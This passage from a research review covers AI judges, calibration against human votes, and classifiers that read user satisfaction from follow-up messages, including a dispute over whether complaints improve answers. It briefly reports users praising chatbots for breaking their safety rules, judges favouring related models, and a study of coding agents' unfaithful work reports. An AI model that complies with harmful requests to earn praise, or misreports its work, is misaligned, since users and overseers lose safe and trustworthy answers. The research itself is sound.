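Using several unrelated judges dilutes each one's favouritism. If one judge in a panel of four gives model A an extra 6.7 points and the others are neutral, A's average rises by only about 1.7 points. Leaving out any judge related to either model would be simpler still. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed between a balanced panel of four model families and panels in which one judge was related to one of the candidates.

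Panels reduce other errors less. When Feng and colleagues combined three strong judges, the rate of inconsistent verdicts on the easy pairs was 6.7%, compared with 7.2% for the best single judge. Combining three weaker judges lowered the rate from 13.3% to 11.6%. Debate between copies of one model usually increased inconsistency, raising the rate for a small Qwen model from 12.9% to 33.4%.

Pooling judges' preferences can also favour the wrong answer when the most expert judge is in the minority. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a coding question, one correct but terse, the other polished but with a fatal bug. A judge with coding expertise prefers the correct answer 62% of the time, while two general judges prefer it only 15% of the time. The pooled rate is about 31%, so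 the answer with the bug wins, and further comparisons only make that result look more certain. The paper proposes estimating the judges' shared preferences separately from each judge's departures from them, so that such disagreements stay visible.

Markdown poses the same problem on a larger scale. Four of Soumik's five judges, from three different companies, strongly preferred it, so a panel of them would too.

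### Calibration against human choices

Another correction uses comparisons that people have already judged. Suppose an AI judge is on average 80% confident in the longer answer when one is much longer, but people choose that answer only 65% of the time. Calibration lowers the judge's confidence in these cases to about 65%. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to many kinds of pairs with a method called CallM, which searches numerical representations of the answers for groups of pairs where the judge is over- or underconfident. The researcher therefore doesn't need to list every bias in advance.

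Across five datasets, the method reduced errors linked to order by a median of 64%, to length by 60% and to model family by 46%. The best of the earlier corrections reduced them by 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy improved by 4.6 points on average, and on a set of 53,800 Arena comparisons it rose from about 63% to 68%. Specifying which pairs involved a difference in order, length or family reduced the errors further.

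This approach requires human labels, and the gains were largest on datasets with tens of thousands of comparisons. On MT-Bench, which has 709 comparisons, the largest remaining error linked to order was 13.4%, compared with 2.8% on the biggest dataset.

This evaluation defines bias as a gap between the judge's confidence and the human choices. If people prefer longer answers, a calibrated judge should prefer them to the same degree. This may be partly why the earlier correction for length did poorly, since it estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long.

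### Whether a judge should copy voters' tastes

When an AI label replaces a missing vote, the judge should share the voters' tastes, including any that seem superficial. If people choose the markdown version of an answer 57% of the time and a judge chooses it 90% of the time, the judge needs correcting to 57%, not 50%. The compar:IA voters showed no preference based on the order of the answers, and voters have no equivalent of a model's preference for its own writing. A researcher can therefore remove a judge's order bias and self-preference without deciding what makes a good answer.

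The right approach is less clear when the labels are meant to show which answer is more accurate or more useful. A preference for bold text is then an error if it wins votes for weak answers, but a useful signal if the bold text helps readers find what they need. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side, which would also make sense for rankings built from AI labels. If two models change places between the rankings, their order depends on how much presentation should count.

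Even a judge meant only to predict votes could misjudge people's preferences if it learned from one kind of conversation and labelled another. In the compar:IA battles where people voted after a single question, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% in longer conversations. Conversation length may not be the cause of this difference, because people choose whether to continue. But nearly nine in ten of the compar:IA votes followed a single question, so a judge calibrated on them would probably give bold text too much weight when labelling long conversations.

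## Reading satisfaction from the user's next message

The other kind of AI label is based on the user's reaction rather than a judge's prediction. It works only if the user's next message contains a reaction and the model recognises it.

### Five kinds of reaction

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts these reactions into five categories. One author read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 reactions in the remaining 223.

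| Category | Typical message | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "What I need is a short letter" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "It broke on Friday, not Monday" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The first four categories count as negative. Asking for clarification is the mildest, since it suggests the answer was broadly right but incomplete.

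Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to the landlord about a boiler that broke on Friday. The first letter fills a page, and the tenant repeats the request but asks for a short letter. This is a rephrasing, so the first letter gets a negative label. The second letter is short but gives the day as Monday. The tenant replies that the boiler broke on Friday, which points out an error and corrects it, so the second letter also gets a negative label. The third letter has the right day at the top but the wrong one further down, and the tenant writes only "Still wrong."

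The fourth letter gets the dates right and mentions the landlord's legal duty to make repairs. The tenant asks whether that duty applies in Scotland. This request for clarification counts slightly against the letter. The chatbot explains the Scottish rules, and the tenant replies, "Great, thanks. Now write a text to my flatmate about it," so the explanation gets a positive label. The chatbot writes the text message, and the tenant closes the window.

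The six answers received four negative labels, one positive label and one blank, although the tenant left with a usable letter. The last answer in a conversation is always left blank because no user message follows it. In Google's Cider Chat, about one answer in six was the last in its conversation, and a third of conversations had only one answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues could use only about a third of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M because the rest were too short.

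Some of the other labels are debatable. The tenant's question about Scotland could mean that the letter was incomplete, or the tenant may just have been curious. A second person labelled 68 of the conversations, and the two readers' agreement on which messages were feedback had a kappa of 0.65. Where both saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

### Learning the rules from thumbs

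Categories fixed in advance may not suit every service. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes SPUR, a method that learns its rules from conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

SPUR has three steps. First, GPT-4 reads each rated conversation and lists up to three ways in which the user's messages expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It may not mention the thumb itself, and it can answer that it found none. Second, GPT-4 condenses these reasons into ten rules for satisfaction and ten for dissatisfaction. There are too many reasons for one prompt, so it works through them in batches of 100 and carries the rules from each batch into the next. Third, GPT-4 applies the twenty rules to conversations that nobody rated. For each rule that fits, it gives 1 to 10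 points according to how much the behaviour is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction. A rule that doesn't fit gets 0. The score of the conversation is

(points for satisfaction) − (points for dissatisfaction)

The tenant's conversation might earn 6 satisfaction points for gratitude and 3 for follow-up questions, and 5 dissatisfaction points for repeating a request and 6 for pointing out errors. Its score would be 9 − 11 = −2. SPUR has no neutral verdict, so this conversation would count as unsatisfactory by a small margin. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) had to treat a band of scores around zero as neutral to compare SPUR with other methods on data that included neutral conversations.

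One of the rules that SPUR learned for Bing Copilot conflicts with the five categories. The rule counts polite, cooperative correction of the chatbot's mistakes as a sign of satisfaction, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues count every correction as negative. The tenant's remark about Friday could therefore be labelled positive or negative. Both readings may be reasonable, because SPUR rates the whole conversation, and people who take the trouble to correct a chatbot politely may be fairly happy with it overall even though the answer they corrected was wrong.

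Lin and colleagues tested SPUR by predicting the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on other Copilot conversations. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of conversations given a label that were labeled correctly) and recall (the share of conversations that should have received the label and did). After learning from 400 conversations, SPUR had an F1 of 75.4%, compared with 68.3% for GPT-4 without the rules. A simple regression on numerical representations of the text reached 73.3%, so SPUR's main advantage over it on this dataset is that a person can read the rules and see why a conversation scored badly.

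The rules don't transfer well between services. On a dataset of booking conversations, replacing the Copilot rules with rules learned from that dataset raised F1 by 20.8%. On two other datasets the gain was a little over 9%. A service therefore needs some rated conversations of its own, but the few users who rate may express pleasure or annoyance differently from everyone else.

Running twenty rules through GPT-4 was too expensive for all of Copilot's traffic, so Lin and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise gratitude and negative feedback, and ran them on the live service for a week. Users gave more of their positive feedback with thumbs and more of their negative feedback in text. Counting thumbs would therefore make the chatbot look better than reading messages would.

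### How well classifiers find the reactions

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, search for reactions in the conversations they had already read. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 matched the 101 the human reader had found. Some mismatches were debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labelled this a request for clarification, while the human reader considered it a new question. When the researchers ran the model on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, it produced 173,859 labels. If its precision was the same on the full dataset, about 75,000 of them would match a human reader's.

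Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran a more thorough test in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 for the exact category. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the same messages with the whole conversation in view. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it flagged only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

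The 61% precision is about what a rule that flagged every message would have achieved, and that rule would have missed no feedback. The LMSYS conversations came from the earlier study's set of conversations already known to contain feedback, and by Liu and colleagues' counts, more than 60% of the messages in the test contained some. GPT-4o-mini did better on short excerpts, each with one request, one answer and a reply that was always feedback. It recognised 69% of those replies, so much of the difficulty may lie in keeping track of a long conversation.

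Other models have been more precise. GPT-4 looked for dissatisfaction in 50 conversations for *WildFeedback* (2024), a training dataset built from such reactions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used Qwen3-30B to sort 489,283 replies, mostly by whether the user accepted the answer, checked it ("What is your source?") or challenged it. One person reviewed 200 replies labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. The reviewer saw only replies with those two labels, so the review did not measure how many checking or challenging replies the model missed.

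| Study | Model | What it looked for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | any of the five categories | 43% | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | any of the five categories | 61% | 36% |
| *WildFeedback* | GPT-4 | dissatisfaction | 83% | 48% |
| Biswas and Lin | Qwen3-30B | challenges to an answer | 92% | not measured |

The studies used different conversations and definitions, so the table doesn't show which models are better. But in two of the three studies that measured recall, the model missed more than half of the reactions that human readers saw.

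Nam and colleagues used a simpler classifier at Google. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rate the tone of each developer's message on a five-step scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. It rated about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. Developers often paste error messages into the chat, and the classifier tended to mistake these for anger, so the researchers used a second prompt to separate out the developer's own words and rated only those.

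Two of the researchers checked the classifier on a sample with 50 turns from each of the positive, neutral and negative groups. It matched their agreed labels 75% of the time overall, 85% on negative messages and 69% on positive ones. A classifier that does well on a balanced sample can still raise many false alarms in a real log, where neutral messages are far more common. Suppose 70 of 1,000 messages express annoyance. If a classifier catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the other 930, it labels 95% of all messages correctly, but 40 of the 100 messages it flags are false alarms.

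Tone is also a narrower signal than feedback, because a user can report a mistake in a neutral tone, as in "It broke on Friday." This probably explains part of the difference between the 8% at Google and the rate that Liu and colleagues found, which was more than half of user messages in the later turns of a conversation.

All these tests compare the classifier with another reader, who may also misjudge what the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) instead used 107 conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such an answer. The paper reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly a classifier's average precision as it flags more and more messages. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

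GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when it saw only the user's message, and about 20% when it also saw the answer the user was replying to. In one case, the user had moved on to another piece of code, and GPT-based models mistook the change of subject for dissatisfaction. Much smaller models that the researchers trained on the task scored 31% to 33%. Another approach, which looked for messages that were unusual compared with the user's previous one, did about equally well. It was better at catching replies such as "SHORTER", from a user who had asked for an Instagram profile text.

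GPT-5.1, which is much newer than the models in the table, did only a little better than chance, though the dataset is small. A better model may not help much, because some dissatisfied users write nothing that shows their dissatisfaction.

### What a reaction means

Silence is hard to interpret even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Like the user who closed the window on the spreadsheet formula, the tenant may have been happy with the last answer or given up on it. Users who stay can also be silent about the last answer, by going straight on to their next request. Biswas and Lin call such replies "accepting", but they mean only that the user did not visibly object. SPUR's rules for Copilot can count silence either way, since a user who shows no frustration earns points for satisfaction, while a conversation that ends abruptly earns points for dissatisfaction.

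Neutral messages are the majority in most of these logs. They made up about 75% of all turns at Google. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 71.7% of a comparison sample of 849 messages to coding agents were neutral and 17.9% were dissatisfied. Counting every neutral message as satisfied would give a very different satisfaction rate from leaving them all out.

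When users react, they mostly complain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted labels from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found about 15 negative reactions for each positive one. They point out that correcting a chatbot can get the user a better answer, while thanking it brings no practical benefit. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied and 6 of them say thank you, while 20 of the 40 dissatisfied users complain. Then 77% of the reactions are complaints, although most users are satisfied.

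The balance also depends on the service and the classifier. By July 2025, an automatic classifier was labelling more than four times as many reactions good as bad in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. But such labels can be very unreliable. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about that research, reports that human annotators agreed on the quality of an interaction with a kappa of only 0.13.

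Many follow-ups are new requests and have little to do with the quality of the last answer. *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found 18 patterns in what people asked next on Naver's conversational search engine. For instance, some users wanted the results in a table, or photos of an exercise that the search engine had described. GPT-4 sorted follow-ups into these patterns with 73% accuracy. In 2,061 exchanges from the live service, people more often restated their request, or dropped or replaced one of its conditions, after a less satisfactory answer. However, trained evaluators rated the satisfaction, so the users may have felt differently.

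Coding conversations have the same ambiguity. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified eleven intentions behind users' messages, including fixing bugs, adding features and questioning the chatbot's response. A request to fix a bug suggests that the earlier code failed, but a request for another feature may mean that it worked. The paper also found that satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and users spent more of their time correcting errors. At Google, conversations with a negative tone averaged about 10 turns, compared with about 4 for neutral ones. Length is only a weak sign of dissatisfaction, since a user making steady progress on a large task may also have a long conversation.

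Users also change their minds. If the tenant had asked for a one-page letter and then complained that it was too long, the first answer would still have followed the request. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested whether language models detect when a new message implicitly contradicts an earlier requirement. The models often missed the conflict and treated the message as normal dialogue. A classifier with this weakness could label a user's change of mind as a chatbot error.

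Praise poses a different problem, because a developer who rewards every praised answer could teach a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than a random sample. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, these requests were also of lower quality, and many came from people who were trying to get a chatbot to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied to encourage it. In WildChat, the requests behind praised answers had the highest average quality, so the risk depends on where the conversations came from. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses the same five categories but discards praise.

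Even a sincere reaction reflects what the user believes about the answer. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that contains a subtle mistake. Still, developers whose messages were scored as more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use Cider Chat in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15.

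### From one answer to a comparison

Like a thumbs rating, each of these labels applies to a single answer. The tenant disliked the first letter for its length and the second for its date but never said which was worse, so neither label can go into a Bradley–Terry model.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest one way to make a preference pair from a single conversation. When a user rephrases a request, the answers before and after respond to roughly the same question, and a researcher can label the later one as preferred. This assumes the later answer is better. In the tenant's case, the researcher would label a short letter with the wrong date as preferred over a long letter that may have had the right one.

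In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to one of two chatbots and compares the average satisfaction in each group. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Alibaba built for these tests. It scores whole conversations from 1 to 5 by applying a simple regression to a language model's internal numerical states, without asking the model to write a verdict. The researchers trained it on 700 conversations that experts had scored. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80, compared with 0.73 for Qwen3-Max as an ordinary AI judge. A smaller version, which also reached 0.73, costs about $4 per 100,000 conversations. In live A/B tests, replacing a yes-or-no measure of satisfaction with these scores reduced random variation by a further 4.5%, which makes small differences easier to detect. The researchers warn that the method may work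 less well on single-turn conversations, where the user gives no feedback.

Classification errors shrink the difference between two chatbots in an A/B test, much as a judge's errors shrink a lead in a ranking. If a classifier catches a share r of the dissatisfied users and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

apparent difference = (r − f) × true difference

Suppose 30% of A's users and 20% of B's are dissatisfied, and the classifier flags half of the dissatisfied users and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 18.5% of A's users and 14% of B's, so the measured difference is 4.5 points when the true difference is 10.

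The formula holds only if r and f are the same for both chatbots. If A's dissatisfied users more often leave without replying, the classifier might catch only a quarter of them. It would then flag 11% of A's users, and A would look like the better chatbot. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the chatbots cause the difference in how users react.

Random assignment balances out differences between users. If a researcher instead pairs an answer that one user complained about with an answer that another user praised, the label may reflect the two people more than the two answers. Differences between users can be large. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 answers that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 during their own conversations. General AI judges, which saw the conversation up to the answer but not the user's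 reaction, had correlations of at most 0.21 with these ratings, and a judge modelled on SPUR reached 0.13. Reusing the same user's earlier ratings gave 0.33, and an AI judge with a summary of that user's past ratings and preferences reached 0.36.

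## What users notice that AI judges miss

The tenant complained that the first letter was too long and that the second gave the wrong day. An AI judge could have caught the wrong day, because the tenant's request gave Friday as the day the boiler broke. But the tenant hadn't asked for a short letter, so no judge could have detected that the first one was too long for this tenant. AI labelling doesn't need the user's reaction if most complaints concern faults that a judge can detect. But if many concern things that a judge can't detect or tends to miss, the follow-up messages in a chat log contain information that more AI judging won't supply.

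Researchers disagree about how useful users' complaints are for improving a chatbot. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that complaints are a noisy signal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, whose five categories of feedback Liu's team had used, replied in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that complaints improve answers, but that AI judges fail to detect the improvement.

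### Answers written with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1,000 from WildChat in which the user seemed to complain about an answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each request. The "informed" answer was based on the request, the old answer and the complaint, and the "fresh" answer was based only on the request. A small reward model then scored the answers, once with the complaint in its input and once without.

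| Win rate of the first answer named | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh against original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Informed against original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Informed against fresh | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The low figures with the complaint hidden are to be expected, because the scorer is then comparing the answers with a request that the user has since changed. Without the complaint, nothing shows that the tenant wants a short letter, so a short letter may look lazy. On WildChat, hiding the complaint cut the informed answer's win rate against the original from 84% to 46%, even though a stronger model had written the informed answer.

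The 48% and 44% are harder to dismiss because the scorer could see what the user had objected to, and the fresh answer still did at least as well without any knowledge of the objection. But the informed answer was also a rewrite of an older chatbot's failed attempt, while the fresh one was written from scratch. Working from a poor draft may have hurt the informed answer as much as knowing the complaint helped it.

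Some of the complaints may have been ordinary messages, because GPT-4o-mini picked them out and often mistook such messages for feedback. If the user had actually moved on to a new request, rewriting the old answer to fit that request would probably make the answer worse.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers, on 20,000 conversations each time. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench and on 500 WildBench tasks. The table compares training on fresh answers with training on informed answers, both for requests whose original answers had drawn complaints.

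| Model and source of requests | MT-Bench, fresh | MT-Bench, informed | WildBench, fresh | WildBench, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Informed answers helped on MT-Bench in three of the four cases and hurt on WildBench in all four. Vicuna-7B scored 26.0 on WildBench before any training, and its score was lower after training on the informed answers. The WildBench tasks are about five times as long as the MT-Bench questions and usually state what the user wants. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

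### Repairing planted errors

To get answers with known faults, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 500 difficult prompts from a later version of Arena-Hard, with answers by OpenAI's o3, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer. They did this for each of four kinds of error: swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number with a wrong one, and reversing a logical condition.

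In one example of an omission, the original answer gives a database command that deletes users whose status is "inactive". The altered answer leaves out that condition, so the command deletes every user. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual complaint for each altered answer, which in this case might be "You forgot to limit it to inactive accounts." Human annotators checked 64 of the altered answers and found 92% clearly wrong.

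Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then each wrote two revisions of every flawed answer, one with the complaint and one without it. Both revisions started from the same flawed answer, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier comparison. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and checked whether each revision had fixed the error.

Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the planted errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it. (The paper's breakdown by type of error averages 80.8% and 49.2% for Qwen3-8B, a slightly smaller gap.) In 1,000 cases from real conversations, complaints also raised the repair rate, from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

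The complaints in the planted test each stated the correction, which made them more informative than some real complaints, where the user writes only "That's wrong". When the simulated complaints said only that, the gain fell from about 9 points to 3 for Gemini 3 Flash, and from about 32 to 10 for Qwen3-8B.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the two revisions, without seeing the complaint. On the planted errors, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's uninformed revision in 37.8% of comparisons and the informed one in 27.2%, and it called the rest ties. On real conversations, it preferred both models' uninformed revisions. The study therefore reproduced Liu and colleagues' result with a newer judge and a fairer comparison.

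Such a preference is not necessarily a mistake, because if both revisions fix the problem, the one written without the complaint may be better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the informed revision fixed the problem and the other did not.

| Problems | Revising model | Cases | Judge chose the repaired version | Judge chose the unrepaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
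| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.9% | 17.3% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% |

When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the complaint in these cases, it judged that only one revision had fixed the problem. Without the complaint, it often chose the other revision.

### Errors that a judge could not have repaired

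Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a model struggles to judge errors it could not have fixed. If a model overlooks the missing condition in the database command, it won't restore the condition when revising the answer or mark the answer down when judging it. Complaints help most with the errors that models overlook, so an AI judge would be a poor way to measure how much they help.

In a test of this argument, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs in which Qwen3-8B had fixed a planted error only when given the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash chose the repaired version in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint. The difference fits the argument, but some errors may be harder for any reader to notice. The 72.2% figure also suggests that Gemini 3 Flash can often recognize errors it can't fix unaided.

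Research on questions with definite answers suggests that AI judges miss mistakes they would make themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. A judge that marks other models against its own answers will accept a wrong answer that it shares, and reject a right answer to a question it got wrong. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) also found that judges did worse on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving judges correct answers written by people helped so much that Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more often than GPT-4o did with AI-written answers.

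The size of the problem depends on how strong the judge is compared with the model it judges. When judging its own revisions, Qwen3-8B chose the repaired version 67.6% of the time, about 13 points less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did on the same revisions. In a smaller test with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 95.2% of the time. The 54.6% in the table therefore does not apply to AI judges in general.

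Inability to repair an error probably isn't the whole explanation either. When the judge compared each flawed answer with the original, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error. Even if all its mistakes were among the 205 errors in the first row of the table, it would have been right on more than three-quarters of those 205. However, the errors were easy to find in that test because the two answers were otherwise identical.

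Two separate revisions differ throughout, and the ones written without the complaint made more changes of style, which are known to influence judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised the unrepaired revisions again, with or without the complaint. In 123 cases, only the version that used the complaint fixed the problem, and the judge chose that version in 34.2% of them. The judge may therefore have been able to recognise many of the errors but did not check for them, or gave them less weight than polish.

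### Showing the judge more

A simpler explanation is that the judge lacked information that the complaint would have supplied. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how judges perform without the material that an answer should respect. In one example, a chatbot read three passages about building costs and replied that they did not give the cost of adding a second floor. The judge found nothing wrong with this cautious answer until it saw the passages, one of which gave a price per square foot.

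Accuracy depended more on whether AI judges saw the source document than on which of three judges was used, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. On a set of claims that should follow from source documents, the judges were 56.5% to 58.7% accurate without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% accurate with it, where guessing would score 50%. A user's complaint can similarly supply information that even the most capable judge would otherwise lack, such as the fact that the user's dates are stored as text.

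The experiment by Liu and colleagues is evidence against this explanation, because their scorer was given the complaint and still rated informed answers no higher than fresh ones. But the scorer was a small reward model, and the old draft put the informed answers at a disadvantage. Nobody in this dispute has reported how a strong judge chooses between two revisions of the same answer when it is given the complaint.

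Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, came closer to that test. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on answers rewritten using the user's follow-up message, and another on answers rewritten from scratch. An AI judge that had also read the user's earlier conversations compared each copy's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The first copy won 52.0% of the time and the second 46.3%. On two standard benchmarks, where the judge had no information about the user, the first copy led by only 0.5 and 1.2 points. These results would fit if models mostly learn from complaints what users want but leave out of their requests, although the benchmarks' different questions could also explain the smaller lead.

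Ten people also took part in that study, but they compared the trained models only with the untrained one, so their judgements did not test the value of the follow-up messages. The researchers used a reward model to discard any rewrite that scored lower than the original answer. Without this filter, the gain over the untrained model was only 2.5 points, which supports the claim that complaints are noisy. But the filter would also discard a genuine repair if the reward model wrongly scored it below the original answer.

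Hints can also make a judge miss faults it would otherwise find. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Blind Spots*, asked four judges to find faults in programs written in COBOL, an old business language. Without hints, the judges found about 45% to 63% of the known issues, and the best of them reached 74% with hints from a rule-based checker. But with hints, the judges found only 45% to 70% of the issues they had found without them. A judge that reads the complaint might likewise focus on that fault and miss a new one that the revision introduced.

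### How far the reply applies to real complaints

The evidence on whether revisions fixed planted errors is solid, because human annotators and the AI checker agreed with a kappa of 0.81 on 94 samples. On 63 samples from real conversations, kappa was only 0.24. Real complaints often don't say what the right answer would be, so neither a person nor a model can easily tell whether a revision fixed the problem.

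This weakens the reply's most striking figure, the 34% for real conversations. The judge chose Gemini 3 Flash's informed revision in 32.5% of all real cases, and in nearly the same share, 34%, of those where the checker marked only that revision as fixing the problem. With planted errors, the same restriction doubled the figure, from 27.2% to 54.6%. Either real repairs had almost no effect on the judge's choices, or many of the supposed repairs didn't fix the problem, and the low kappa makes the second explanation hard to rule out. The checker's verdicts on real conversations did carry some information, because for Qwen3-8B the restriction raised the figure from 35.0% to 54.0%.

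No human check validated the judge's choices between revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried one on a small scale, but found that the answers were too long and the subjects too varied for annotators to compare them reliably. The annotators also could not be sure that a revision which fixed one fault had not introduced another.

The reply also covers only about half of real complaints, because Gemini 3 Flash kept only the 47.9% it judged relevant to anyone who asked the same question. It set aside the rest as personal or tied to one user's situation. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a personal requirement, not pointing out a fault in the recipe. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of these decisions.

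Most people who ask for pasta do not want a vegan dish, so leaving out the vegan request makes sense when training a chatbot for everyone. It is harder to justify when the label is meant to replace this user's missing vote, because this user would surely have voted for the vegan recipe. Liu and colleagues did not filter complaints this way, which may account for part of the disagreement. Personal complaints would lower the informed answer's score whenever the scorer could not see the complaints, and training on them could teach a model to add things nobody requested.

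Bias in the judge does not easily explain the training results either. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks with the same instructions, yet models trained on informed answers scored higher on MT-Bench and lower on WildBench. If GPT-4 generally undervalued what the models had learned from complaints, they should have scored lower on both. The bias might still be stronger on WildBench's harder tasks, where GPT-4 would overlook more errors.

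Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they did not train any models. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that doesn't rely on AI judges. Its method compares the probability a model assigns to each word of an answer before and after the user's next message is added to its input, then trains the model towards the second set. That message is the only new information in the process.

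Qwen3-8B scored 83.9% on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions. Its score rose to 85.0% after training on 14,000 conversations selected for feedback, and to 84.5% after training on randomly chosen conversations. The gains are small, but they suggest that a model can learn something from follow-up messages.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Liu and colleagues have shown that using complaints does not reliably produce answers that AI scorers prefer, or small models that GPT-4 grades as better. They haven't shown that the users who complained would have been just as happy with a fresh answer. The reply shows that complaints help models repair known errors and that a strong judge can prefer an answer that still contains the error, but it doesn't establish how often this happens with real users' complaints.

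The users who complained are best placed to decide. After a complaint, a chatbot service could write two revisions of the answer, one using the complaint and one not, and show them in random order for the user to choose between. About 190 choices would probably be enough to detect a 60% preference for the revision that used the complaint. The service should include personal complaints but report them separately. For coding questions, it could also run both revisions against tests, which would show whether a repair worked without relying on anyone's opinion.

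AI judges would then compare the same pairs, first without the complaint and then with it. If users had no preference for the informed revisions, the doubts about complaints would be justified. If users preferred them and the judges did so only after reading the complaint, researchers could largely solve the problem by adding the user's next message to the judges' prompt. If the judges still chose the other revisions, they would be unsuitable for measuring the value of complaints, and researchers would need the users' own choices or a test that a program can run.

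## Training models on labels derived from conversations

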